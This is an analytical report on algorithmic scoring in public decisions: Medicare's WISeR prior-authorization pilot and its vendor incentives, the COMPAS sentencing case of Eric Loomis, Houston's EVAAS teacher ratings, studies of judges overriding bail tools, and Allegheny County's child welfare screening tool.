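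CMS says it will audit vendors regularly to check their decisions against the coverage rules. The results feed into the quality score, which can reduce payments by at most 10%. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 qualifying refusals of back injections, worth $190,000 at the top score. If careless refusals lowered its score to the minimum, it would lose $19,000, but it could recover that with 112 more qualifying refusals. The score alone is a weak deterrent. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a vendor from the pilot, which would cost the vendor years of income. Those powers give vendors a strong reason to avoid errors that CMS would notice, but less reason to take care over borderline cases.

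Under the single-payment rule, a vendor gains nothing by refusing the same request repeatedly, because each resubmission adds costs but no income. The vendor still keeps the reward for the first refusal if the doctor gives up. Under the participant guide, a request counts as new if it is sent more than 120 days after the first decision or comes from a different doctor, so a second refusal of the same treatment could apparently earn a second payment.

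A vendor also loses its payment if the refusal is overturned on appeal, but few refusals are likely to reach an appeal. Medicare's appeal rights apply to denied claims, not to refused requests. To appeal, the doctor must first warn the patient in writing that Medicare isn't expected to cover the procedure, then perform it, bill Medicare and wait for the denial. If the patient goes without the procedure, there is no claim to appeal and the vendor keeps its payment. Appeals were also uncommon in the inspector general's study of Medicare's private plans.

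CMS has also added an exemption for doctors with good records, available from July 2026 at the earliest. A doctor who makes at least ten requests and has 90% of them approved can skip the reviews for a year or more. Vendors earn nothing from exempt doctors, yet the vendors' decisions determine which doctors qualify. This probably does no harm for cheap services. Under the assumed figures, reviewing ten requests for injections costs the vendor $400 and a single refusal earns it $190, so it is better off exempting the doctor. For nerve stimulators, one refusal in ten would earn the vendor $4,750, so it would have a reason to keep reviewing the doctor's requests.

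### Medicare's case for the pilot

CMS argues that some doctors bill for expensive procedures that don't help the patient and may cause pain, bleeding or infection. Spending on skin substitutes suggests that the problem is real. According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, it ranged from $143 per person in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma, compared with $310 nationwide. Differences in patients' health seem unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Two health economists at the USC Schaeffer Center also think the pilot could save Medicare money.

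The usual system catches little of this. The regional contractors that process Medicare claims are paid for the cost of their reviews, and people check fewer than 1% of claims. A vendor paid a flat fee per request would make the most money by approving everything quickly, while paying for results gives vendors a reason to look for waste. CMS says vendors must still apply the existing coverage rules, and that doctors who ask first know in advance that Medicare will pay, provided they document and bill the service correctly.

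Medicare had already used this kind of payment for its recovery auditors, who receive a share of the overpayments they find. They review claims after Medicare has paid them, so their mistakes can cost a doctor money, but a mistake by a WISeR vendor can also stop a patient from getting treatment.

### Who now holds the authority

Four Democratic senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). The health department argued that its notice announcing WISeR was only guidance and did not change anyone's eligibility for care.

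GAO disagreed in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision dated 12 May. It found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over the selected services from the regional contractors to the vendors. The contractors still formally approve or deny each claim, but they have to follow the vendor's decision. Doctors in the six states also have little choice about taking part. GAO reasoned that the change could affect which claims Medicare pays, because the vendors use new technology and are paid for reducing spending. It concluded that the notice was therefore a rule that CMS had to send to Congress.

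GAO called the pilot's ultimate effect unclear and did not find that vendors were refusing care improperly. It noted that clinicians must make the final decision on refusals. The regional contractors are private insurers, so the pilot did not move authority from public officials to a company. The technology and the method of payment are what is new. GAO's decision still supports Mulligan and Bamberger's argument that an agency can make policy when it hires a vendor, and it gave Congress a procedure for voting on this policy.

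In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that the vote followed party lines. But a month earlier the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR, according to Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. That bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

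### The first months

Much of the evidence about the launch comes from a public-records lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. The EFF published about 1,000 pages in September and more in October. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) summarises the September pages. The October records include letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. Hanson describes the letters and the replies.

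| Vendor and state | Problem CMS identified | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed a compressed start and said the faults were technical and did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of denials that raised questions | None in the release |
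| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None in the release |

Most of these faults seem to result from a rushed launch. CMS started the pilot six months after announcing it, despite warnings that this was too soon. A vendor earns nothing extra from a broken portal or an unsent letter, and slow decisions lower its quality score.

EFF reports that about a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. This plan ran against its financial interest, because the formula would pay it nothing for those approvals. Ohio doctors still complained of long waits in March. One described patients crying in pain while they waited, and another had cases that had gone more than six weeks without a tracking number. Payment for refusals is a poor explanation for these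 delays, since Innovaccer had planned to approve every request.

Virtix's record is harder to explain this way. In the first three months it refused more requests than it approved, according to EFF, and two vendors together refused more than 20,000. A payment for refusals might be expected to produce this result. However, not every refusal left a patient without care, because some doctors will have resubmitted successfully. Vendors can also refuse a request over missing documents, which is likely to happen often while doctors are learning a new system. Virtix's refusals would be more worrying if most were on medical grounds and other clinicians, reading the same files, would have approved the requests.

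CMS required Virtix to submit a plan to correct its performance, as described in Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). But CMS acted because Virtix had missed 72-hour deadlines, which are much easier to prove than wrong decisions.

In April, the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals, which said that approval alone now took four to eight weeks. Patients used to have the whole procedure within about two weeks. Hanson notes that the hospitals had also hired staff to handle the paperwork. Hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure, so they aren't neutral, but their account fits other reports. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, found doctors and patients who called the pilot "horrendous", and EFF's records include a request that went unanswered for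 83 days. Even if these delays came only from the launch, patients in pain had to wait through them.

### Fewer procedures

In October 2026, *JAMA* published the first study of the pilot's effect on treatment, by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. They used Epic Cosmos, a large database of electronic health records, to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country in 2024, 2025 and the first half of 2026. Patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer epidural steroid injections than expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026).

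The underlying changes appear in Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, a physician's commentary.

| Services | Change in pilot states | Change in other states |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other services in the pilot | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for the pilot but never included | −2% | +5% |

The bottom row covers two services that were planned for the pilot but that CMS delayed, as it announced in *Medicare Program; Delayed Implementation of Certain Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2026). If doctors in the pilot states had been cutting back for some unrelated reason, use of these services should have fallen too. It barely changed, which suggests that the pilot caused most of the decline. The gap of seven percentage points in that row wasn't statistically significant, but it means a small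 part of the decline could have had another cause.

The records included patients outside Medicare, so if the pilot affected only people in traditional Medicare, use among them must have fallen by more than these averages.

Refusals are only one possible reason for the decline. Some doctors may have stopped submitting requests, as EviCore's executive said happened with heart scans in Vermont. In that case Medicare saves money without owing the vendor anything. Others may have postponed procedures while their requests awaited review. The decline was largest in the first three months and smaller in the next three, as would happen if backlogs cleared or doctors learned which documents to send. Barnett said doctors may be adapting rapidly, and questioned whether the extra work is justified if it changes little about who gets care.

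None of this shows whether patients were worse off, which Neprash called the key question that the study couldn't yet answer. Many of the missing injections may have been useless, in which case those patients were spared the risks. Others would have relieved pain. Telling the two groups apart would require data on patients' pain, mobility, painkiller use and later surgery.

### What is not known about the AI

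Outsiders know far more about how Medicare pays WISeR's vendors than about the vendors' software. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the software's accuracy, bias or tendency to invent information. The records released so far include the vendors' agreements with CMS, the guide to audits and quality scores, and applications from 66 companies. But EFF says little is known about how the algorithms work, including what data they were trained on. If a vendor trained its software on past insurance decisions, for example, the software could repeat the patterns of insurers whose refusals are often overturned on appeal.

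It is also unclear how much the software influences the clinician. CMS says in its FAQ that any recommendation against approval will come from a licensed clinician, "not a machine". But PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports CMS as saying that vendors use AI to issue initial decisions and a clinician signs off before any formal denial. In the FAQ's version the clinician makes the judgement, whereas in PYMNTS's version the clinician checks one the AI has already made, and may be prone to automation bias.

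No one has published how often clinicians approve a request that the software would have refused. Even that figure would be hard to interpret, because disagreement in 2% of cases could mean that the software is very accurate or that the clinicians are barely checking the requests. CMS could find out which by giving a random sample of the files to independent clinicians who can't see the software's output or the vendor's decision. The answer will matter more if the pilot grows, and CMS considered adding MRI scans, cancer treatment and air ambulances in a planning document from June 2025.

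## Secret scoring formulas in court: a Wisconsin sentence and Houston's teachers

The companies in Medicare's pilot have disclosed little about how their software works, and vendors often treat such details as trade secrets. This secrecy is especially difficult for public bodies, because the law requires many of them to give reasons for their decisions. A judge has to explain a sentence, and a school district has to tell teachers why it is dismissing them. In 2016 and 2017, two US courts considered whether a public body can meet that duty if it relies on a score whose formula is unknown to both the body and the person affected.

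### Eric Loomis's risk score

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, the court ordered a background report, which included an assessment from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool that California's prison department had evaluated in 2007.

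According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score the risk of misconduct before trial, of any reoffending and of violent reoffending, each from one to ten. Each score places the defendant in a group of people with similar histories and does not estimate the individual's chance of reoffending. Wisconsin's corrections department warned its staff that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing supervision would score medium or high for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence.

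Loomis scored high on all three. The background report cautioned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor still cited them as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment, and imposed sentences totalling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

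Loomis could see 21 of the questions and answers behind his scores, including twelve previous arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. But he couldn't see how COMPAS turned the answers into scores, because its developer, Northpointe, treated the weights and the calculation as trade secrets. Neither side could prove how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men.

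### Why the court allowed the score

All seven justices upheld the sentence. Loomis had relied on a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because the judge had used a report that the defence never saw in full. The Wisconsin justices thought his case was different because he had the same copy of the assessment as the judge, and could correct the answers or argue that other facts made the scores wrong.

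He also argued that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence. The court replied that this would be a problem if the score had determined the sentence, but that a judge could weigh it with other evidence. It also held that a tool would misclassify both men and women if it ignored the difference in their reoffending rates. The sentencing judge had said after imposing the sentence that it "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, which helped the state's case.

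The court did restrict how judges use the scores. Judges may use them to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, and to set the conditions of supervision. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. These rules are hard to apply together, because using low scores to divert some defendants from prison also affects which defendants are not diverted.

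Any background report containing a COMPAS assessment must now also warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
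- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools also need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The developer had made the last point himself in an interview with ProPublica, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

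### Can a judge use the warning?

The warning about race indicates in which direction scores may be wrong, but not by how much. ProPublica had analysed about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that COMPAS was far more likely to overstate the risk of Black defendants than of white ones. Northpointe disputed this. A Wisconsin judge who accepted ProPublica's finding would still not know whether to treat a Black defendant's score of 8 as a 7 or a 4.

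Disclosing the weights would not answer that question either. The judge would need to know how often Wisconsin defendants with each score reoffend, broken down by race, which can be calculated from old scores and later court records without the formula. New York had tested COMPAS on its own offenders and found its accuracy satisfactory. A 2010 California study of that state's offenders found that the general reoffending score met the conventional standard but the violence score did not. Wisconsin chose COMPAS for statewide use in 2012 and had not finished such a study four years later.

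The weights matter more for avoiding double counting. The sentencing judge said that COMPAS "reinforced" what Loomis's record already suggested. But according to Northpointe's guide, the scores depend largely on criminal history, so the judge was partly counting the same arrests twice. Doctors have the same problem when a sepsis score rises because they have ordered a test. The rule about independent reasons doesn't prevent this, since a judge can cite the defendant's record as a separate reason even though it also helped produce the score. Only the weights would show how much the score adds to what the judge already knows.

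COMPAS may add very little to what a judge can learn from the case file. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson cited a study in which four facts found in that file (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

Abrahamson agreed with the result but thought the court had not understood the tool. The justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the history and accuracy of COMPAS, but the court refused without comment. "The court needed all the help it could get," Abrahamson wrote. She would have required trial judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. This would be a useful discipline, but trial judges have no more information about COMPAS than the justices had.

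The decision did not require Northpointe, the vendor, to disclose anything. Under its newer brand, equivant, the company told customers in a notice titled *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS.

### How Houston scored its teachers

From 2011, Houston's school district rated many teachers with a "value-added" model, which tries to measure how much a teacher contributes to pupils' progress. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a product called EVAAS. In 2014 the teachers' union sued on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017).

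The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) describes the calculation in outline. SAS compared the average growth in test scores of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is:

index = (pupils' growth − average growth) ÷ standard error

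The index sorted teachers into five categories. Those between −1 and 1 were not detectably different from average, those from −2 to −1 were "below", and those under −2 were "well below". The categories therefore reflect certainty as well as performance. If two teachers' pupils both fall 3 points short of average growth, the teacher with a standard error of 1.4 has an index of −2.14 and is "well below", while the teacher with a standard error of 1.6, perhaps because of a smaller class, has an index of −1.88 and is "below".

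The difference could affect someone's job, because the district made a low score an official ground for not renewing a contract. The district treated teachers who scored about −2 or lower as ineffective, and in 2012 it set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of them. It also judged principals on whether the district met this goal. In each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014, only 20% to 25% of these teachers left, far fewer than the goal required.

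### Why the district could not check a score

SAS would not give its algorithms or software to the teachers or the district. The district admitted that it did not verify the scores and had not hired anyone else to do so. Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them, but could not reproduce a score from these. The teachers' expert had much more access to the underlying code and could not reproduce one either.

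Even a known mistake was hard to correct. Each teacher's score depended on other teachers' pupils, so correcting one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district. The district told teachers that it would have to pay for the rerun and that everyone else's scores might change. The court called this "house-of-cards fragility" and pointed out that nobody could confirm one score without the data behind all of them.

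Loomis could at least check whether COMPAS had the right number of arrests for him, but a Houston teacher could not check most of the inputs to the score. The officials who relied on the score knew little more than the teacher, so they could dismiss someone without being able to explain why the score was right.

### What the Houston court decided

The US Constitution requires a public employer to give most of these teachers a fair hearing before dismissing them. The Houston court relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples were then destroyed, and an appeals court held that the controllers should have had the chance to have the samples tested independently. The Houston court thought the teachers were in the same position because they had no way to test their scores.

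The district replied that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. A similar argument had succeeded in Wisconsin, but the court in the Houston case said it "beggars belief" that an officer would freely disregard a score the district used to identify ineffective teachers. The outcomes differed because the district's written goals showed how much the score counted in practice.

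The district also argued that fair treatment could not require SAS to reveal its secrets and go out of business. The court agreed that SAS could keep its secrets, but said that if they prevented a fair hearing, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy.

This was a narrow victory for the teachers. The court was concerned with whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly, not whether they measured good teaching. It rejected the argument that using the scores was irrational, because the law lets governments use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results. Under this reasoning, a district could use a poor measure as long as teachers could check the calculations. The court also did not settle the case, but only refused the district's request to dismiss the fair-hearing claim before trial.

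The two sides settled in October 2017, before trial. The district had ended its contract with SAS the year before. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on value-added scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

### Principals' own ratings

Besides pupils' test results, a teacher's appraisal included the principal's rating of their classroom teaching, which should have provided an independent check. The teachers alleged that the district required principals to align these ratings with the SAS scores. The district denied having such a policy. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found enough evidence on each side to leave the facts in dispute, but dismissed the related claim on legal grounds. Nobody has therefore established how many principals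 changed their ratings, or whether any were ordered to.

If they did, the score counted for much more than the district's rules stated. In 2014–15, pupils' results made up 30% of the appraisal and classroom teaching 50%, so the score would have determined 80% if classroom ratings simply followed it. A dismissed teacher would also have seen two apparently separate pieces of evidence that agreed. Principals had a reason to go along with this because their own appraisals depended partly on how many low-scoring teachers left.

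### Access without publication

Neither court made a vendor disclose its formula. The consequences of that secrecy fell on the defendant in Wisconsin and on the public employer in Houston. The Houston outcome gives other employers a reason to ask for a score that can be checked before they sign a contract.

Courts can also let one side's experts inspect a formula in confidence. A New Jersey appeals court ordered this in 2021 in State v. Pickett, a murder case involving TrueAllele, a commercial program for analysing DNA. But in People v. Wakefield (2022), New York's highest court upheld a conviction although the defence had not seen TrueAllele's source code. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that such a person is entitled to an explanation of how the company used their data.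 A company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in seeing the information. Confidential inspection protects the vendor's business, but it helps only people who can afford an expert or have a lawyer who finds one.

### Judges who depart from the formula

Professionals might not decide better with more information and freedom, although these objections to secret scores assume they would. The Wisconsin justices noted that judges and corrections officers had often decided on treatment and supervision by intuition or habit. If that is the alternative, a defendant might be better off with an accurate formula that nobody in the courtroom understands.

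*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A risk tool recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

The researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look worse just for being more lenient. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the researchers asked how many of the 80% with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested before their case ended. Some of those people were in jail, so nobody could see what they would have done if released. But the court assigned judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers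 used those judges' cases to estimate the missing outcomes.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% did no better than random overrides would have. After a defendant in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges became harsher towards low-risk defendants, although the arrest gave them almost no information about the next defendant. In a survey, these judges also put far more weight on demographic factors such as race than the better judges did.

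Secrecy can't explain these results, because the city had developed the tool itself, and judges had training in the scoring and a list of the factors. So disclosing a formula may be necessary for a fair hearing and still not help the professional spot its mistakes.

The other 10% of judges beat the tool, apparently by making better use of information it lacked. In the survey they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances. They were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise for a court to reliably identify this group and let only them override the tool.

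The measure of success counts arrests, which also depend on policing, but not the harm detention does to defendants, such as losing a job. Because the comparison holds the release rate fixed, it can't show whether judges should release more people. The measure suits bail better than sentencing, because the judges in this city could legally consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. At sentencing, a judge may also consider punishment, deterrence and rehabilitation.

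In the early 2000s Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just on either side of the threshold for recommending an alternative to prison or jail. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore influenced judges, but they still locked up more than half of the people recommended for alternatives.

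Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the change. They found no overall change in imprisonment of nonviolent offenders and no robust evidence of less reoffending. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who had high scores because youth strongly predicts crime. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame, though this leniency looks like a mistake when measured by reoffending.

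If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', rather than the actual 4. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the recommendations strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences. Whether that would be an improvement is a moral question, which judges can address only if they know that youth counts against the defendant in the score.

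Racial disparities grew in the courts where the scores had most influence, partly because judges, when using their discretion, were more lenient towards white defendants than Black defendants with the same high score.

Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Kentucky offered an unusual chance to test this, because judges there already had risk ratings when a law in June 2011 added a recommendation not to require money for bail from anyone rated low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the court officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

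Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law made no recommendation. For defendants near the threshold, the recommendation alone increased decisions not to require money bail by 30–40%. The ratings were calculated as before, so the judges were not responding to a better prediction. Albright attributes the change to the recommendation shifting some of the blame for a bad outcome from the judge to the legislature. The results fit this explanation, but the study did not directly measure blame or assess whether the new decisions were better.

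The legislature's choice of threshold was a policy decision with large effects. In an earlier version of the paper, covering about 131,000 cases, Albright (2024) calculated that 90% of defendants fell below the threshold of 14 points. Judges had previously set bail without requiring money for only 32%. A threshold of 4 would have roughly matched existing practice. Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation.

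Judges' behaviour around elections also suggests that they worry about blame. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct barely changed.

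## Child welfare screening under public and private control

Companies owned the formulas that scored Eric Loomis and Houston's teachers, and kept them secret. A public body could avoid such secrecy by owning its tool and publishing how it works. Comparing two US child welfare agencies gives a rough test of this remedy. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, owns the model that scores calls to its child abuse hotline. Illinois paid for scores from two Florida organisations that would not explain their formula, and announced in December 2017 that it was ending the contract.

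### Allegheny County's score

The hotline receives about 14,000 allegations a year, according to Hurley's magazine article *Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?* (2018), which the Irish Examiner reprinted. A call screener takes the report, looks up the family in the county's databases and recommends whether to investigate, usually within half an hour. A supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires the county to investigate the most serious allegations, including physical and sexual abuse. Staff have discretion over the rest, such as neglect, truancy and parents' drug use. These discretionary cases make up about four-fifths of referrals, according to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024).

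The county wanted help deciding which calls to investigate because staff had made serious mistakes. Between 2010 and 2014, it received 18 calls about children who later died or were gravely injured because of their parents' maltreatment, and staff had decided not to investigate eight of those calls. According to Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county invited proposals in 2014 and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. This outside team built the tool, but they trained it on the county's records and the county owns it. Screeners began using it in August 2016.

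*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, which combined two models. One estimated whether a child would be reported again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated whether a child would enter foster care within two years if it did. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, with 20 for the 5% of children at highest predicted risk. The screener saw one number, the highest score that either model gave to any child in the referral.

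If the foster care model scored any child in a referral 18 or higher, the tool labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in". A supervisor could still decide against investigating, but had to go through an override process. For lower scores, staff could disagree with the tool without an override.

Screeners received the score without an explanation. The county had published the tool's criteria, but when Hurley examined one family's files, it was impossible to say for certain what had produced the family's score of 19. Publishing a model with more than a hundred inputs lets researchers study it, but doesn't show a screener with half an hour why a particular family scored high.

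### Immediate safety and future removal

That family came to the county's attention in late 2016. A three-year-old had told a preschool teacher about a man bleeding and shaking on the floor at home, and the teacher had learned from the news that the mother's boyfriend had died there of an overdose. The screener, Timothy Byrne, found unsubstantiated allegations going back to 2008. The new report did not meet the legal minimum for an investigation. Byrne entered "low risk" and "no safety threat", then ran the tool. After seeing the score of 19, Byrne and a supervisor decided to investigate.

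The caseworker found food in the fridge but no beds. The three children said they had no worries about their mother's care. The caseworker could not reach the mother again for two months, then learned that she had failed her last three drug tests. The county obtained an emergency order and removed the children.

The county removed the children, as the tool had predicted. But it rarely removes a child from a home it hasn't investigated, and it investigated this one because of the score. Nobody can know whether the children would have come to harm otherwise. The outcome also doesn't show that Byrne was wrong about their immediate safety, which was a different question.

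A screener deciding whether to investigate needs to know what will happen to the child if nobody does. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), which uses hotline screening as a test case for language models, explains that ordinary records are a poor guide to this because an investigation and the services that follow can change what happens next. Of Allegheny's two original models, the one that predicted a new report after a decision not to investigate came closer to what the screener needs to know, but the "mandatory" label depended on the other model.

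The tool also uses foster care placement as a stand-in for harm, much as the Optum score used cost as a stand-in for illness. Placement is a decision by the agency and a court. Allegheny County (2019) accurately described the tool as predicting a later foster care placement. In October 2026, the county wrote on its website that the score estimates the likelihood of "experiencing harm within two years". A parent or new screener who read only the later description could easily mistake a forecast of the county's decisions for a forecast of abuse.

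Experienced screeners knew that the tool's predictions did not match what they were trying to decide. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) draws on about 37.5 hours of observations and interviews with nine screeners and four supervisors. The tool had been in use for five years and was still a source of tension. Staff decided how much to rely on it based partly on their knowledge of this mismatch and partly on case details the model lacked. They also felt pressure from the organisation over how they used it. The study covers thirteen people in one office, but its account of the disagreement fits what managers said.

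Erin Dalton, then a deputy director of the county's human services department, told Hurley that screeners wanted to focus on the immediate allegation instead of the child's risk a year or two later. "They call it clinical decision-making. I call it someone's opinion," Dalton said. At the time, the county was preparing to limit how freely screeners and supervisors could override the highest and lowest scores.

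The county had a reason to consider more than the latest call. In 2011, two brothers aged seven and four died in a fire after their mother left them alone to go to work. The agency had received numerous calls about the family and screened out all of them. A series of reports can reveal a danger that no single report does, and a model can combine those reports more easily than a hurried screener can.

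Accuracy figures can't settle this dispute because they measure decisions against one side's goal. If a screener closes a case in which the child is safe today, and the child enters foster care 18 months later, the county's measure counts the decision as an error, even though the screener may have correctly answered the question as they understood it. A county government has a better claim than a software company to decide what the hotline is for. But screeners need to know what has been decided, or they will keep overriding the tool for reasons their managers regard as mistakes.

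### When the scores were wrong

A software fault gave researchers a rare chance to see how staff responded to incorrect scores in real cases. After the tool's launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool missed parts of some families' histories. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores screeners should have seen and compared them with the displayed scores and the decisions staff made. Their data covered 11,802 referrals between January 2015 and December 2017, including 19 months before the launch.

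Staff took the tool into account. After its launch they still investigated about 45% of referrals, probably because the agency lacked the resources for more, but they chose different ones. Among referrals whose correct score would have earned the "mandatory" label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff noticed many of the errors in the displayed scores. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Caseworkers opened a case for services in more than half of the underestimated referrals they investigated, compared with 15% of the other referrals they investigated. Staff investigated 66% of all referrals labelled "mandatory", and 57% of those given that label by mistake.

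Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the top band, they investigated overestimated referrals about as often as correctly scored ones. The 57% is also well above the usual 45%, so the mistaken label may have led to investigations of some families. But most errors were small, and many of these families would have scored fairly high anyway.

Several differences may explain why these screeners did so much better than the bail judges whose overrides mostly made outcomes worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that screeners could still open the databases, where the missing facts were intact. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and it is unclear whether people trained with the score would look as carefully. The two studies also measured different things. The bail study compared judges' decisions with what defendants later did. The Allegheny study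 mainly examined whether staff behaved as if they had seen the correct score, which tests whether they can catch faulty data but not whether they would notice a correctly calculated score that was a poor guide to a particular child.

### Racial gaps with and without the screeners

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had followed the tool automatically, which it says it never does. They assumed an automatic system would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more. In April 2022 the county told the researchers that some of their data contained errors and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with the corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The table uses the corrected figures for referrals where staff had discretion. Its last row applies the same method to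 a stricter rule, using the study's count of children with the "mandatory" label.

| Who or what decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, "mandatory" label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

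Staff discretion reduced the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates by 10.8 percentage points compared with the assumed automatic system. Part of that difference comes from the choice of threshold, because investigating every child with a score of 15 or more would mean investigating 58% of children, many more than staff did. The stricter rule, with its higher threshold, produces a smaller gap in percentage points but a larger relative gap. Under that rule, Black children would be 56% more likely than white children to be investigated, compared with 36% under the looser rule and 16% with staff deciding. By either measure, the gap would have been larger with the tool alone than with staff deciding.

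However, the gap was almost the same in staff decisions before the tool was introduced. A gap also does not prove unfair treatment, because rates of need may differ between the groups.

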